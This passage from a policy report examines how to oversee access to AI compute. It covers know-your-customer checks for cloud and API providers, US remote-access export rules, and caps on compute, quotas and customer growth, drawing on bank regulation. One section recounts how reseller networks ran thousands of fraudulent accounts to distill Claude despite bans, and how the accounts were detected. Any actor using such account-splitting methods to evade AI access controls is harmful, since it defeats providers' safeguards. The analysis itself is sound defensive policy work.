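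By November the Bank of England was more worried. In the next edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and considers trouble increasingly likely to spread from one area to another. The hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That is around 8% of all bonds from high-quality corporate borrowers, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Smaller deals can matter too. The Bank warns that trouble at one firm can affect the terms on which others finance similar projects, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

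Most of this money has little to do with the number of developers. A thousand small API customers could go bankrupt without a hyperscaler missing a payment, and most hyperscalers have low debts and high credit ratings. The failure of one very large developer would matter far more, because cloud companies have borrowed money expecting it to pay them. Growth in the number of developers adds to financial risk mainly when lenders finance small cloud companies that depend on a few young companies, or when investors treat that growth as proof that demand will last.

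### Whether newcomers add diversity

One argument for welcoming new developers is that a varied industry is less likely to fail all at once. This is a good argument if the newcomers differ from existing developers. Suppose 1,000 developers use the same base model, which has a 1% chance each year of a serious flaw, and another 1,000 developers enter the market.

| Newcomers' model | Average failures a year | Chance that exactly 1,000 fail | Chance that all 2,000 fail |
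|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 20 | 0% | 1% |
| A different model with half of its risk in common | 20 | 1% | 0.5% |
| A different model with no risk in common | 20 | 2% | 0.01% |

If the newcomers use the same model as the existing developers, the chance of a total failure stays at 1%, but a total failure now affects twice as many developers. If they use an entirely independent model, a total failure is about 100 times less likely, and customers of the developers that fail can turn to the others. The average number of failures doubles in every case, so using different models makes the additional risk easier to bear but doesn't remove it.

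The middle row is probably the most realistic. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that leading models from different companies share many weaknesses, and even unrelated models may run on the same cloud. Five companies own 71% of the world's compute, so newcomers have few large clouds to choose from.

New cloud companies and model makers can add more diversity than new customers can, because they give everyone an alternative. But a small cloud that rents its chips to Microsoft, which then rents them to its own customers, adds capacity without giving those customers an independent supplier. A model maker that starts from somebody else's open-weight model may inherit that model's flaws.

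Small suppliers may also be less reliable. If 1,000 developers move from one provider with a 1% yearly chance of failing to five independent ones with a 3% chance each, the average number of developers who fail rises from ten a year to 30, but the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year drops from one in a hundred to about one in 40 million. Having fewer failures on average is better for services that people can do without for a day, but for those that hospitals or payment systems rely on, the additional small failures may be worth accepting to avoid the large one.

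To find out which case applies, a supervisor could add each developer's base model, cloud and main software to the register, along with any backup the developer has tested. It would then have to ask the suppliers the same questions. If 40% of developers use one model provider and 30% use another, and both providers rent from the same cloud with no alternative, a failure of that cloud could stop 70% of developers. A supervisor that had asked only the developers would put the maximum at 40%.

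## Checking new customers before and after they get access

A supervisor needs to know who the developers are as well as which suppliers they share. Access providers can check developers' identities before giving them compute, much as banks must by law check people who want an account. Banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, mainly to keep out money launderers and people who finance terrorism.

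### A procedure borrowed from banks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that American cloud companies adopt a version of the know-your-customer checks that banks use. Companies would investigate only customers who rent more compute than a threshold set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest the amount that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Only a handful of models had used that much by 2023, and a developer that can spend $50 million on training, the estimated cost of GPT-4, can afford to complete the paperwork. Officials would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as algorithms become more efficient or raise it as society gets better at coping with powerful models.

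A customer above the threshold would have to provide its company name, proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a broad description of its project. It would also have to name its beneficial owners, which American rules define as the people who own at least 25% of a company or have substantial control over it, directly or through other companies. The cloud company would check the answers against government registers. Most customers could answer easily, because their banks have already asked the same questions.

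Next, the cloud company would keep a running total of each customer's use. It already bills by the chip-hour, and it can convert chip-hours into FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. For example, a developer that rented 5,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of their top speed would trigger the warnings after about 61 and 98 days and reach the threshold after 123. With 50,000 chips, the second warning would come only two and a half days before the threshold, too late for a proper investigation. Egan and Heim expect few such surprises, because a customer has to negotiate an order of that size with sales staff, who can start the checks before anyone signs a contract.

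A customer that passed the initial checks would be checked again if its use changed, for example if it ordered far more compute than its project needs, or if its chips showed a pattern typical of training when it had promised only to run a finished model. Cloud companies would report customers that match a government profile of high risk, such as those that are on a sanctions list, can't explain where their money comes from, or want much more compute than the most advanced models need. They would refuse customers where the rules required it and record each refusal.

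The history of banks' checks on customers suggests that companies neglect such checks unless regulators enforce them. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties, and compliance was low. After they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. Some split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 a day that banks had to report, a practice called structuring that is now a crime.

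A developer could likewise divide its work among several accounts or cloud companies, though this is less convenient than dividing a payment because training works best on one large, closely connected group of chips. Cloud companies could also compare customer lists, but competitors who exchange such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what companies may share, and point to a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest.

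### What a provider can see

Identity checks depend partly on what customers are willing to admit, so a provider also needs evidence of what they do. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare compute providers to airlines, which must keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to let some people board. They propose four roles for providers. As securers, providers protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they track how much compute each customer uses. As verifiers, they check that customers' identities and activities match what those customers have reported. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

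Regulators often have to rely solely on AI companies' own reports, and a cloud company's records offer an independent check. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 5×10^24 FLOP, half the EU's systemic-risk threshold, while its cloud bills show 10 million H100-hours. At 40% of top speed, that is about 1.4×10^25 FLOP. The developer may have lied, but the report may also be honest, because Egan and Heim point out that experiments and trial runs can make the total two to four times what the final training run takes. An investigator would have reason to ask questions but couldn't tell from the bills alone whether the report was honest.

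Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies can probably use technical data on how the chips are running to distinguish training a very large model from running a finished one. But without access to the customer's code and data, the companies can't tell what data a model learned from or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Some clouds also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that this technology will eventually let a customer prove one fact, such as that it ran a safety test, without revealing anything else.

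API access needs a different procedure. Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell ready-made models from their definition of compute providers, and Egan and Heim deal mainly with training. A model provider often knows less about who is behind a small account than a cloud company knows about a large renter, but it knows more about what the customer is doing, because every request passes through its servers.

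| What the provider can find out | Company that rents out chips | Company that sells API access |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the bill | Yes | Yes |
| How much the customer uses | Yes, in chip-hours | Yes, in tokens |
| Whether the customer is training a model | Probably, from how the chips run | Only if the training happens on its own servers |
| What the customer asks a model to do | Not without the customer's consent | Usually, from the requests |
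| Who uses the customer's own product | Only if the customer reveals it | Only if the customer reveals it |

Enforcing the rules conflicts with a provider's interest in revenue, especially when the customer is part of the same company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, because a laboratory owned by a provider could otherwise avoid the checks. But Google would then be checking Google DeepMind, and a supervisor would have to verify the results itself.

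### What became of the American rules

Both papers built on rules that the United States was preparing at the time. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify their customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. In 2023, President Biden added a duty to report foreign customers who train very capable models, through Executive Order 14110.

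In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. According to the law firm Akin (2024), the rule would have made American cloud companies identify the beneficial owners of every account, foreign or domestic, and take responsibility for foreign firms that resell their services. It would have covered storage and ordinary processing as well as AI chips, and so reached far more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme.

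The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Order 14110. The revocation removed the basis for reporting large training runs, though the 2021 order could still support the identity checks. The newest American requirements for customer checks come from export controls. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires a buyer to have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

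### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a company based in China that could not buy the most advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, restricts this. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier plan for worldwide chip controls that the government never enforced.

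An exporter of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of the relevant chips, including chips in separate data centres that operate as one. Chips used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

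An H100 is rated at 15,840, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the trigger of 12 million. The National Law Review (2026) reaches the same number with a rating of 15,832, and calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would be enough. At $2 an hour each, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The trigger is far below the scale of the leading labs but well above what a small firm needs to run a chatbot.

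The rule also differs from Egan and Heim's threshold in that it counts the computing power a customer can use at one time, whereas they count the total work a customer has done, which builds up over months. A provider can apply a capacity limit on the first day of a contract. But it can miss a large training run on a smaller group of chips, which a running total would eventually catch.

The licence requirement extends to the customer's customer. Suppose a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre to train a model for a client in Shanghai, with whom the data centre has no contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule still applies if the exporter knows that the developer is training, helping to train or merely providing a model for a restricted company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License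 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. A chip seller therefore has to ask the data centre how it checks its customers, and the data centre has to ask its customers about theirs.

If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This keeps sellers from profiting by not asking, which is a common problem with bank-style checks.

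The rule still applies after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips legally needs a licence if it later starts to serve restricted customers above the trigger. One that was already providing restricted customers with "significant" computing power has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose. It is also unclear whether a data centre must add separate restricted customers together. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each would exceed the trigger only if counted together.

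Lawyers also question whether the Bureau had the authority to issue the whole rule. The Bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The Bureau later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the Bureau itself thought it needed a new law. The best answer to this objection is that the rule regulates chips as well as a service. It treats switching chips to a forbidden use as a transfer, even if they never leave the building, and the Bureau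 already licensed transfers.

The Bureau's claims about the past are harder to defend. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". Government agencies may also have disagreed with each other. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials attribute the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split.

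The rule is designed for export control and would be a poor test of whether a new developer is dangerous. The trigger depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, not on how the customer tests its models. A careful Chinese hospital group could trigger it by renting 758 H100s, but an American startup could rent 50,000 without triggering it, however reckless it was. The rule also doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because they haven't been exported. A safety supervisor could still benefit from it, since data centres will have to trace their customers' owners and measure how much compute each customer can use.

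### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The best evidence on the limits of identity checks comes from API access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used Claude's answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access in China, so the companies went through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

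The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce without looking suspicious. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. Some shared payment methods or sent requests at coordinated times, and many sent variations of the same request, all aimed at the same few abilities. Anthropic traced the accounts to particular companies through technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. MiniMax's campaign was by far the largest, with more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic caught it while it was still running.

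Anthropic is the only source for these figures. It competes with the three companies and supports export controls, which the findings help to justify. The figures exclude any accounts that Anthropic failed to detect, so they can't show what share of fraudulent accounts it catches. They also don't prove that identity checks are useless, because Anthropic doesn't say which checks the accounts had passed. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Still, the case shows the weakness of examining applicants one at a time.

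### Why most flagged applicants are innocent

When malicious applicants are rare, even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100,000 developers apply for access and 50 of them are malicious. A check that detects 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 45 malicious developers and about 1,000 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
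| Malicious applicants | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest applicants | about 1,000 | about 98,950 | 99,950 |

About one in 23 flagged applicants is malicious, so a provider that refused them all would turn away about 1,000 honest developers to stop 45 malicious ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 45 could do with the access and how easily they could get it elsewhere.

A second review of the flagged applicants would improve the result. If it were as accurate as the first check and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would correctly refuse about 40 malicious applicants and wrongly refuse about ten honest ones. But about five malicious applicants would pass the second review after failing the first check. At three hours each, the reviews would take about 3,100 hours, or nearly two people's working year. If applications rose to 400,000 and the provider hired nobody,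 the same reviewers would have 45 minutes for each case.

Refused applicants can also apply to other providers. A malicious developer with a 10% chance of passing any one provider's check has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent checks. Providers would reduce this risk by sharing their refusals, but an honest developer wrongly flagged by one might then be refused by all the others.

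The same arithmetic is a reason to check only customers above a compute threshold. Suppose only 2,000 of the applicants want enough compute to train a large model, and ten of these are malicious. The check would catch nine and wrongly flag about 20, so nearly a third of those flagged would be malicious. Reviewers could spend days on each flagged applicant. But a threshold exempts everyone below it, including anyone who plans to run a cyberattack with a downloaded model and a few dollars of compute. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would not catch less advanced models that could help with weapons or hacking.

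### Admitting customers in stages

A provider that is unsure about a new customer could give it limited access at first and more as it builds a record. American regulators have treated new banks similarly. The FDIC has traditionally required a new bank to keep capital of at least 8% of its assets for its first three years, compared with the 5% that an established bank needs to count as well capitalised. Examiners also visit new banks more often. In 2009, during a wave of bank failures, the FDIC extended the three-year period to seven years and required new banks to get approval before making major changes to their business plans. It restored the three-year period in 2016.

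The approval requirement carries over well to compute. A developer that has permission to run a customer-service chatbot could need a new check before it starts training biology models, however long it has been a customer. The capital requirement carries over less well, because a bank's capital absorbs losses on its loans, but a developer's money cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. Closer supervision of newcomers is also most useful when problems show up early. But in Yom's study, new banks' troubles mostly began only after the extra supervision ended, and a malicious developer could likewise behave well until its limits rose. A provider should therefore base its decisions on changes in use as well as account age.

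Staged access fails if one organisation can open many accounts. This is less of a problem with banks, because one organisation can't open thousands of them. If Anthropic had limited each new account to 1,000 exchanges, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts could still have held 24 million in total, 50% more than Anthropic reported. The provider therefore has to apply the limit to all accounts under common control, which requires identifying owners and looking for coordinated behaviour.

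New cloud companies resemble new banks more than new developers do. A supervisor could inspect a new provider's customer checks more often in its first few years and have it report any change in the kind of customer it accepts. That would put most of the extra work on a small number of providers rather than on thousands of their customers.

### Privacy and the burden on small developers

Checks on customers create records that governments may misuse and hackers may steal. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes this problem in the 2024 proposal. To separate foreign customers from American ones, cloud companies would have had to demand documents from Americans too. They would also have had to record the internet address and time of every visit by a foreign customer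 and keep the records for long periods. CDT argued that requiring companies to report foreign customers' details conflicted with an American law that forbids companies to disclose them without a subpoena or other legal process, and warned that the proposal might also conflict with European data protection law.

Egan and Heim's scheme avoids much of this because it covers few customers and relies on billing data. The methods that exposed the fraudulent accounts at Anthropic were more intrusive because they involved analysing what customers asked the model. A model provider could limit the intrusion by having software scan requests and staff read only those it flags. Some intrusion is hard to avoid, because a provider can learn almost nothing about a small customer's intentions from its size and spending.

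The cost of checks falls most heavily on small developers. If a full ownership check costs $2,000 in staff time and documents, it adds about 0.015% to the yearly bill of a developer renting 758 H100s. The same check would triple the yearly cost for a student who spends $1,000 on API access. Banks' experience suggests that the total could be large. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022, including about $41 billion in the United States. Their own scheme would cost far less because it would cover few customers, but the 2024 proposal called for identifying the owners of every account.

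Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and a full investigation only for those above the threshold. This fits the screening arithmetic and would leave most small developers with little to do. For the few whom a check wrongly flags, the delay may be worse than the paperwork. A startup with six weeks of cash can't wait a month for a second review the way a large company can, so providers should have to give reasons for a refusal and decide appeals quickly. Otherwise some honest developers will turn to open-weight models or less careful cloud providers.

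## Setting caps on compute, quotas and growth

Customer checks determine who gets access to compute, but they don't limit how much each customer gets. A developer that passes every check can still make a mistake, and a mistake with 50,000 chips may do far more damage than one with 50. A cap is an upper limit on compute or access, or on how fast either may grow. A supervisor could cap how much compute one developer uses, how much goes to a country or class of customers, how much each API account can be used, or how quickly a provider adds customers.

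### Limits on one developer's compute

A limit on a developer's total compute, or on its largest training run, is meant to hold back the most capable models, which usually take the most compute to train. It does little to reduce the risk from many small developers, because most of them would never come near the limit. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and ask for identity documents once it reaches a threshold. The companies could enforce a limit with the same total by cutting customers off instead. Developers who own their chips would have to let inspectors in, because no cloud company keeps a record of what they do.

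The strictest proposals would set a single worldwide limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a smaller group could not easily break the ban.

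This limit is far below current practice, since Meta used 38 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1-405B. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because better algorithms could let developers build a dangerous system with much less compute. For the same reason, they would forbid some research that makes training more efficient. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

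Critics doubt that compute is the right thing to limit. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A harmful biology model the size of AlphaFold 2 would fall below the treaty's threshold for a ban, although inspectors might notice it. A training limit also doesn't restrict existing models, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run thousands of copies of them. Whether the treaty is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely the next, much larger models are to be catastrophic. People who think this unlikely will see the treaty as sacrificing a lot of useful research for little extra safety.

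### Country quotas and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to rationing compute by country. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused, and all other countries had quotas. The limits below come from Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

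| Who the limit applied to | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | about 50,000 |
| The same country, if it gave the US government certain assurances | 1,580 million TPP | about 100,000 |
| One buyer using the exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | about 1,700 |
| An approved cloud company from a top-tier country | 25% of its compute in middle-tier countries, and 7% in any one of them | depends on the company |

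American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Companies based in middle-tier countries could apply for their own allocations, which did not count against their country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS set these allocations about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

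The quotas were meant to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and trusted countries, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The Bureau also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. It could enforce the quotas through a small number of chip sellers, because it controlled the licences for large shipments.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that the quotas were so small that most countries would get less computing power than a single leading American company. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 35 times the basic quota. Reflection AI, a startup, now rents nearly as much compute from SpaceX as the rule would have allowed a country over three years. Every country also got the same amount, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out. That is roughly one H100 for every 29,000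 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta.

The chip makers Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would push countries to buy from China instead, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Both companies stood to lose sales, but some governments objected too. The rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the top tier, and the European Commission said it would damage American relations with dozens of countries.

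The quota was also a loose limit on what a country could train. A country that put 50,000 H100s in one data centre and ran them at 40% of their top speed could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Perkins Coie estimates that such a run would have been roughly twice the size of the largest at the time. But xAI's Grok 4, released six months later, used five times as much compute as that run would have.

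A limit on the chips in a country doesn't necessarily limit who uses them. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes how the Singapore-based company Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Diffusion Rule tried to prevent this kind of indirect access by attaching conditions to licences and exemptions, so the quota still depended on somebody checking the customers.

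Nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked, because they never came into force. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Department of Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally repealed it, removing the three tiers, the controls on model weights and the exception for small orders, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the repeal mostly formalised what the Bureau was already doing. The new rule's trigger of 12 million TPP is less than half the old limit for small orders, as WilmerHale points out, but it applies to compute for restricted companies rather than to whole countries.

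A gentler alternative to a fixed quota is to place more requirements on buyers as their orders get larger. The Department of Commerce drafted such a rule and withdrew it in March 2026. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for fast approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Buyers of more would have had to accept inspections, and those planning clusters of 200,000 or more would probably have needed an agreement between governments and an investment in American data centres. Under such a system, a buyer who needs 1,001 chips faces extra requirements rather than the refusal that a fixed quota of 1,000 would bring.

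### Caps on API accounts

Model providers already cap API use. OpenAI and Anthropic sort accounts into usage tiers, which limit how much a customer can spend per month and how many requests it can send per minute. The limits rise as an account builds a payment record. They mainly serve a commercial purpose, keeping any one customer from overloading the servers or running up a bill it can't pay. They also restrict what an unknown customer can do before anyone has looked at its behaviour, and the provider can enforce them automatically.

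Usage tiers work best against misuse that needs many requests, such as distillation or mass fraud, and are much weaker when a few requests are enough. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a computer network costs about $46 with one open-weight model, so an account with a limit of $100 a month could run two. Tiers based on payment raise limits for customers who spend more, however they behave, so a patient criminal can qualify for higher limits as easily as a legitimate customer such as a hospital.

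A developer can get around usage tiers, or any other form of staged access, by splitting its usage across many accounts, but the cost of doing so varies. If a provider limits each new account to $1,000 a month, a developer that wants $50,000 of access needs 50 accounts. If a false identity costs $10 and the provider finds and closes half of the accounts every month, the developer spends $250 a month on replacements, which adds 0.5% to its bill. If the provider accepted only registered companies, and each cost $500 to set up, the replacements would cost $12,500 a month, or 25% of the bill. The cap is the same in both cases, so its effectiveness depends mostly on the provider's identity checks. The provider could also lower the limit to $100, which would force the developer to run 500 accounts, but the lower limit would also apply to every honest newcomer.

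Export rules have had to address splitting too. The Diffusion Rule's limit on small orders applied to the total a buyer received from all exporters in a year, and the buyer had to certify that it was within the limit. The November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together to prevent splitting. A model provider that set one limit for all accounts with the same owner would also need its resellers' customer records, because some of those accounts may buy through a reseller.

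### How falling costs weaken a fixed quota

Even a cap that nobody evades gets weaker every year, because the same amount of money or compute buys more capable AI. In the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one case it fell much faster. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents.

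Suppose a supervisor limits each unchecked customer to $100,000 of API access a year at today's prices. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the same work will cost about $7,700 next year and $590 the year after. If the cap stays at $100,000, each customer will be able to buy 169 times as much work of the same quality after two years.

The supervisor can't cut the cap by a factor of 13 every year, because the rate at which costs fall varies too much. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new ability falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also differ between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. For most customers, a cap that shrank on a fixed schedule would soon be either too loose to matter or needlessly strict.

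Setting the quota in FLOP or chip-hours rather than dollars helps only a little. It removes the effect of cheaper hardware, but Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI has fallen about six times as fast as the price of compute, so most of the decline must come from other sources, such as more efficient models and lower profit margins. A supervisor could instead cap access to a particular ability, for example by limiting who may use any model that passes a test of hacking skill. That cap would still cover the same ability as prices fell, but more and more models would pass the test. Anyone could download some of these models and run them on a consumer graphics card, where caps on accounts or rented chips would not apply.

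In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model to argue that controls weaken as the cost of an ability falls, even if the government changes nothing, because more people find the ability worth acquiring. Measures that raise the cost, such as export controls and cloud access rules, delay its spread only for a limited time. Sytsma recommends using that time to strengthen defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have become cheap. In biology, these might include laboratory materials. On this view, a compute quota needs an expiry date and a plan for what defenders will do before then.

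### Matching growth to the number of reviewers

A cap on growth is meant to keep a provider from signing up customers faster than it can check them. The supervisor would enforce the cap on the provider, which already knows how many customers it has. If a provider has N customers and can properly review R new ones in a quarter, its customer base should grow by at most R/N that quarter. For example, a provider with 2,000 large customers and enough staff to review 150 new ones a quarter should grow by no more than 7.5% a quarter.

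A supervisor who fixed the cap at 7.5% would soon have a problem, because 7.5% of a larger customer base is more than 150. If the provider grew at the maximum rate without hiring more reviewers, the number of customers without a proper review would increase as follows.

| After | Total customers | Added since the start | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,671 | 671 | 600 | 71 |
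| 2 years | 3,567 | 1,567 | 1,200 | 367 |
| 3 years | 4,764 | 2,764 | 1,800 | 964 |

The supervisor should therefore recalculate the percentage every quarter, or cap new customers at 150 per quarter. Existing customers also take up reviewers' time. If each needs a recheck every two years, and a recheck takes a fifth as long as a first review, the 250 rechecks due each quarter take as much time as 50 first reviews. That leaves time for only 100 new customers, which lowers the cap to 5%.

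Even a cap of 7.5% a quarter allows growth of only about 34% a year, while the number of Anthropic's large customers rose more than twelvefold in a year. The cap would severely restrict a provider in that position unless it hired many more reviewers. This is partly intended, because the provider would have to expand its safety staff to expand its sales. But it might speed up its reviews instead, so the supervisor would still have to repeat a sample of them to check their quality.

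### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

In February 2018, the US Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo to keep its assets below their end-of-2017 level of $1.95 trillion until it repaired its management. The order followed what Banking Dive describes as widespread abuses of consumers. According to Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025), Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that the bank would not expand until it could do so safely. To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and pay for an outside review of the improvements.

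This took more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after also completing its own assessment. It ended the last part of the order in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). Without the cap, a bank growing by 4% a year would have been about a third larger by June 2025, so Wells Fargo had a strong reason to satisfy its supervisor. But the Federal Reserve had also ordered the bank to make the improvements, and one case can't show whether the order or the cap mattered more. The delay also suggests that a cap can keep a problem from growing without fixing it quickly.

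The case supports capping a compute provider's growth in response to proven failures. If a supervisor found that a cloud company was approving customers without checking who owned them, it could freeze the company's customer numbers until an outside reviewer confirmed that the checks worked. The company could keep serving its existing customers, so a freeze would do less harm than closing it. But seven years is a long time in AI, so the supervisor would need to judge the repairs within months.

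### Australia's limit on loans to property investors

Australia applied a growth cap to a whole industry. In December 2014 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, told them it would look closely at any lender whose loans to housing investors grew by more than 10% a year. It worried that investors were borrowing heavily while house prices were rising fast. The 10% figure was a benchmark rather than a legal maximum, but in March 2017 APRA warned that exceeding it would trigger an immediate review of the lender's capital.

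The cap shifted bank lending away from investors but barely changed the total. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessing the Effects of Housing Lending Policy Measures* (2018) compared 31 lenders' actual approvals with a forecast based on their past behaviour and on economic conditions. In the first year, approvals of investor loans were about 13% below the forecast, while loans to people buying homes to live in rose by enough to leave total lending almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the policy worked as intended, since APRA was worried about investors in particular, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the cap from that of the tighter lending standards APRA announced at the same time.

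Banks first tried to meet the benchmark by being more selective, but this was not enough. Investor lending slowed sharply only after about six months, when banks raised interest rates for investors. Cloud companies might also respond to a growth cap by raising prices. This would exclude the customers least able to pay, who are not necessarily the most dangerous.

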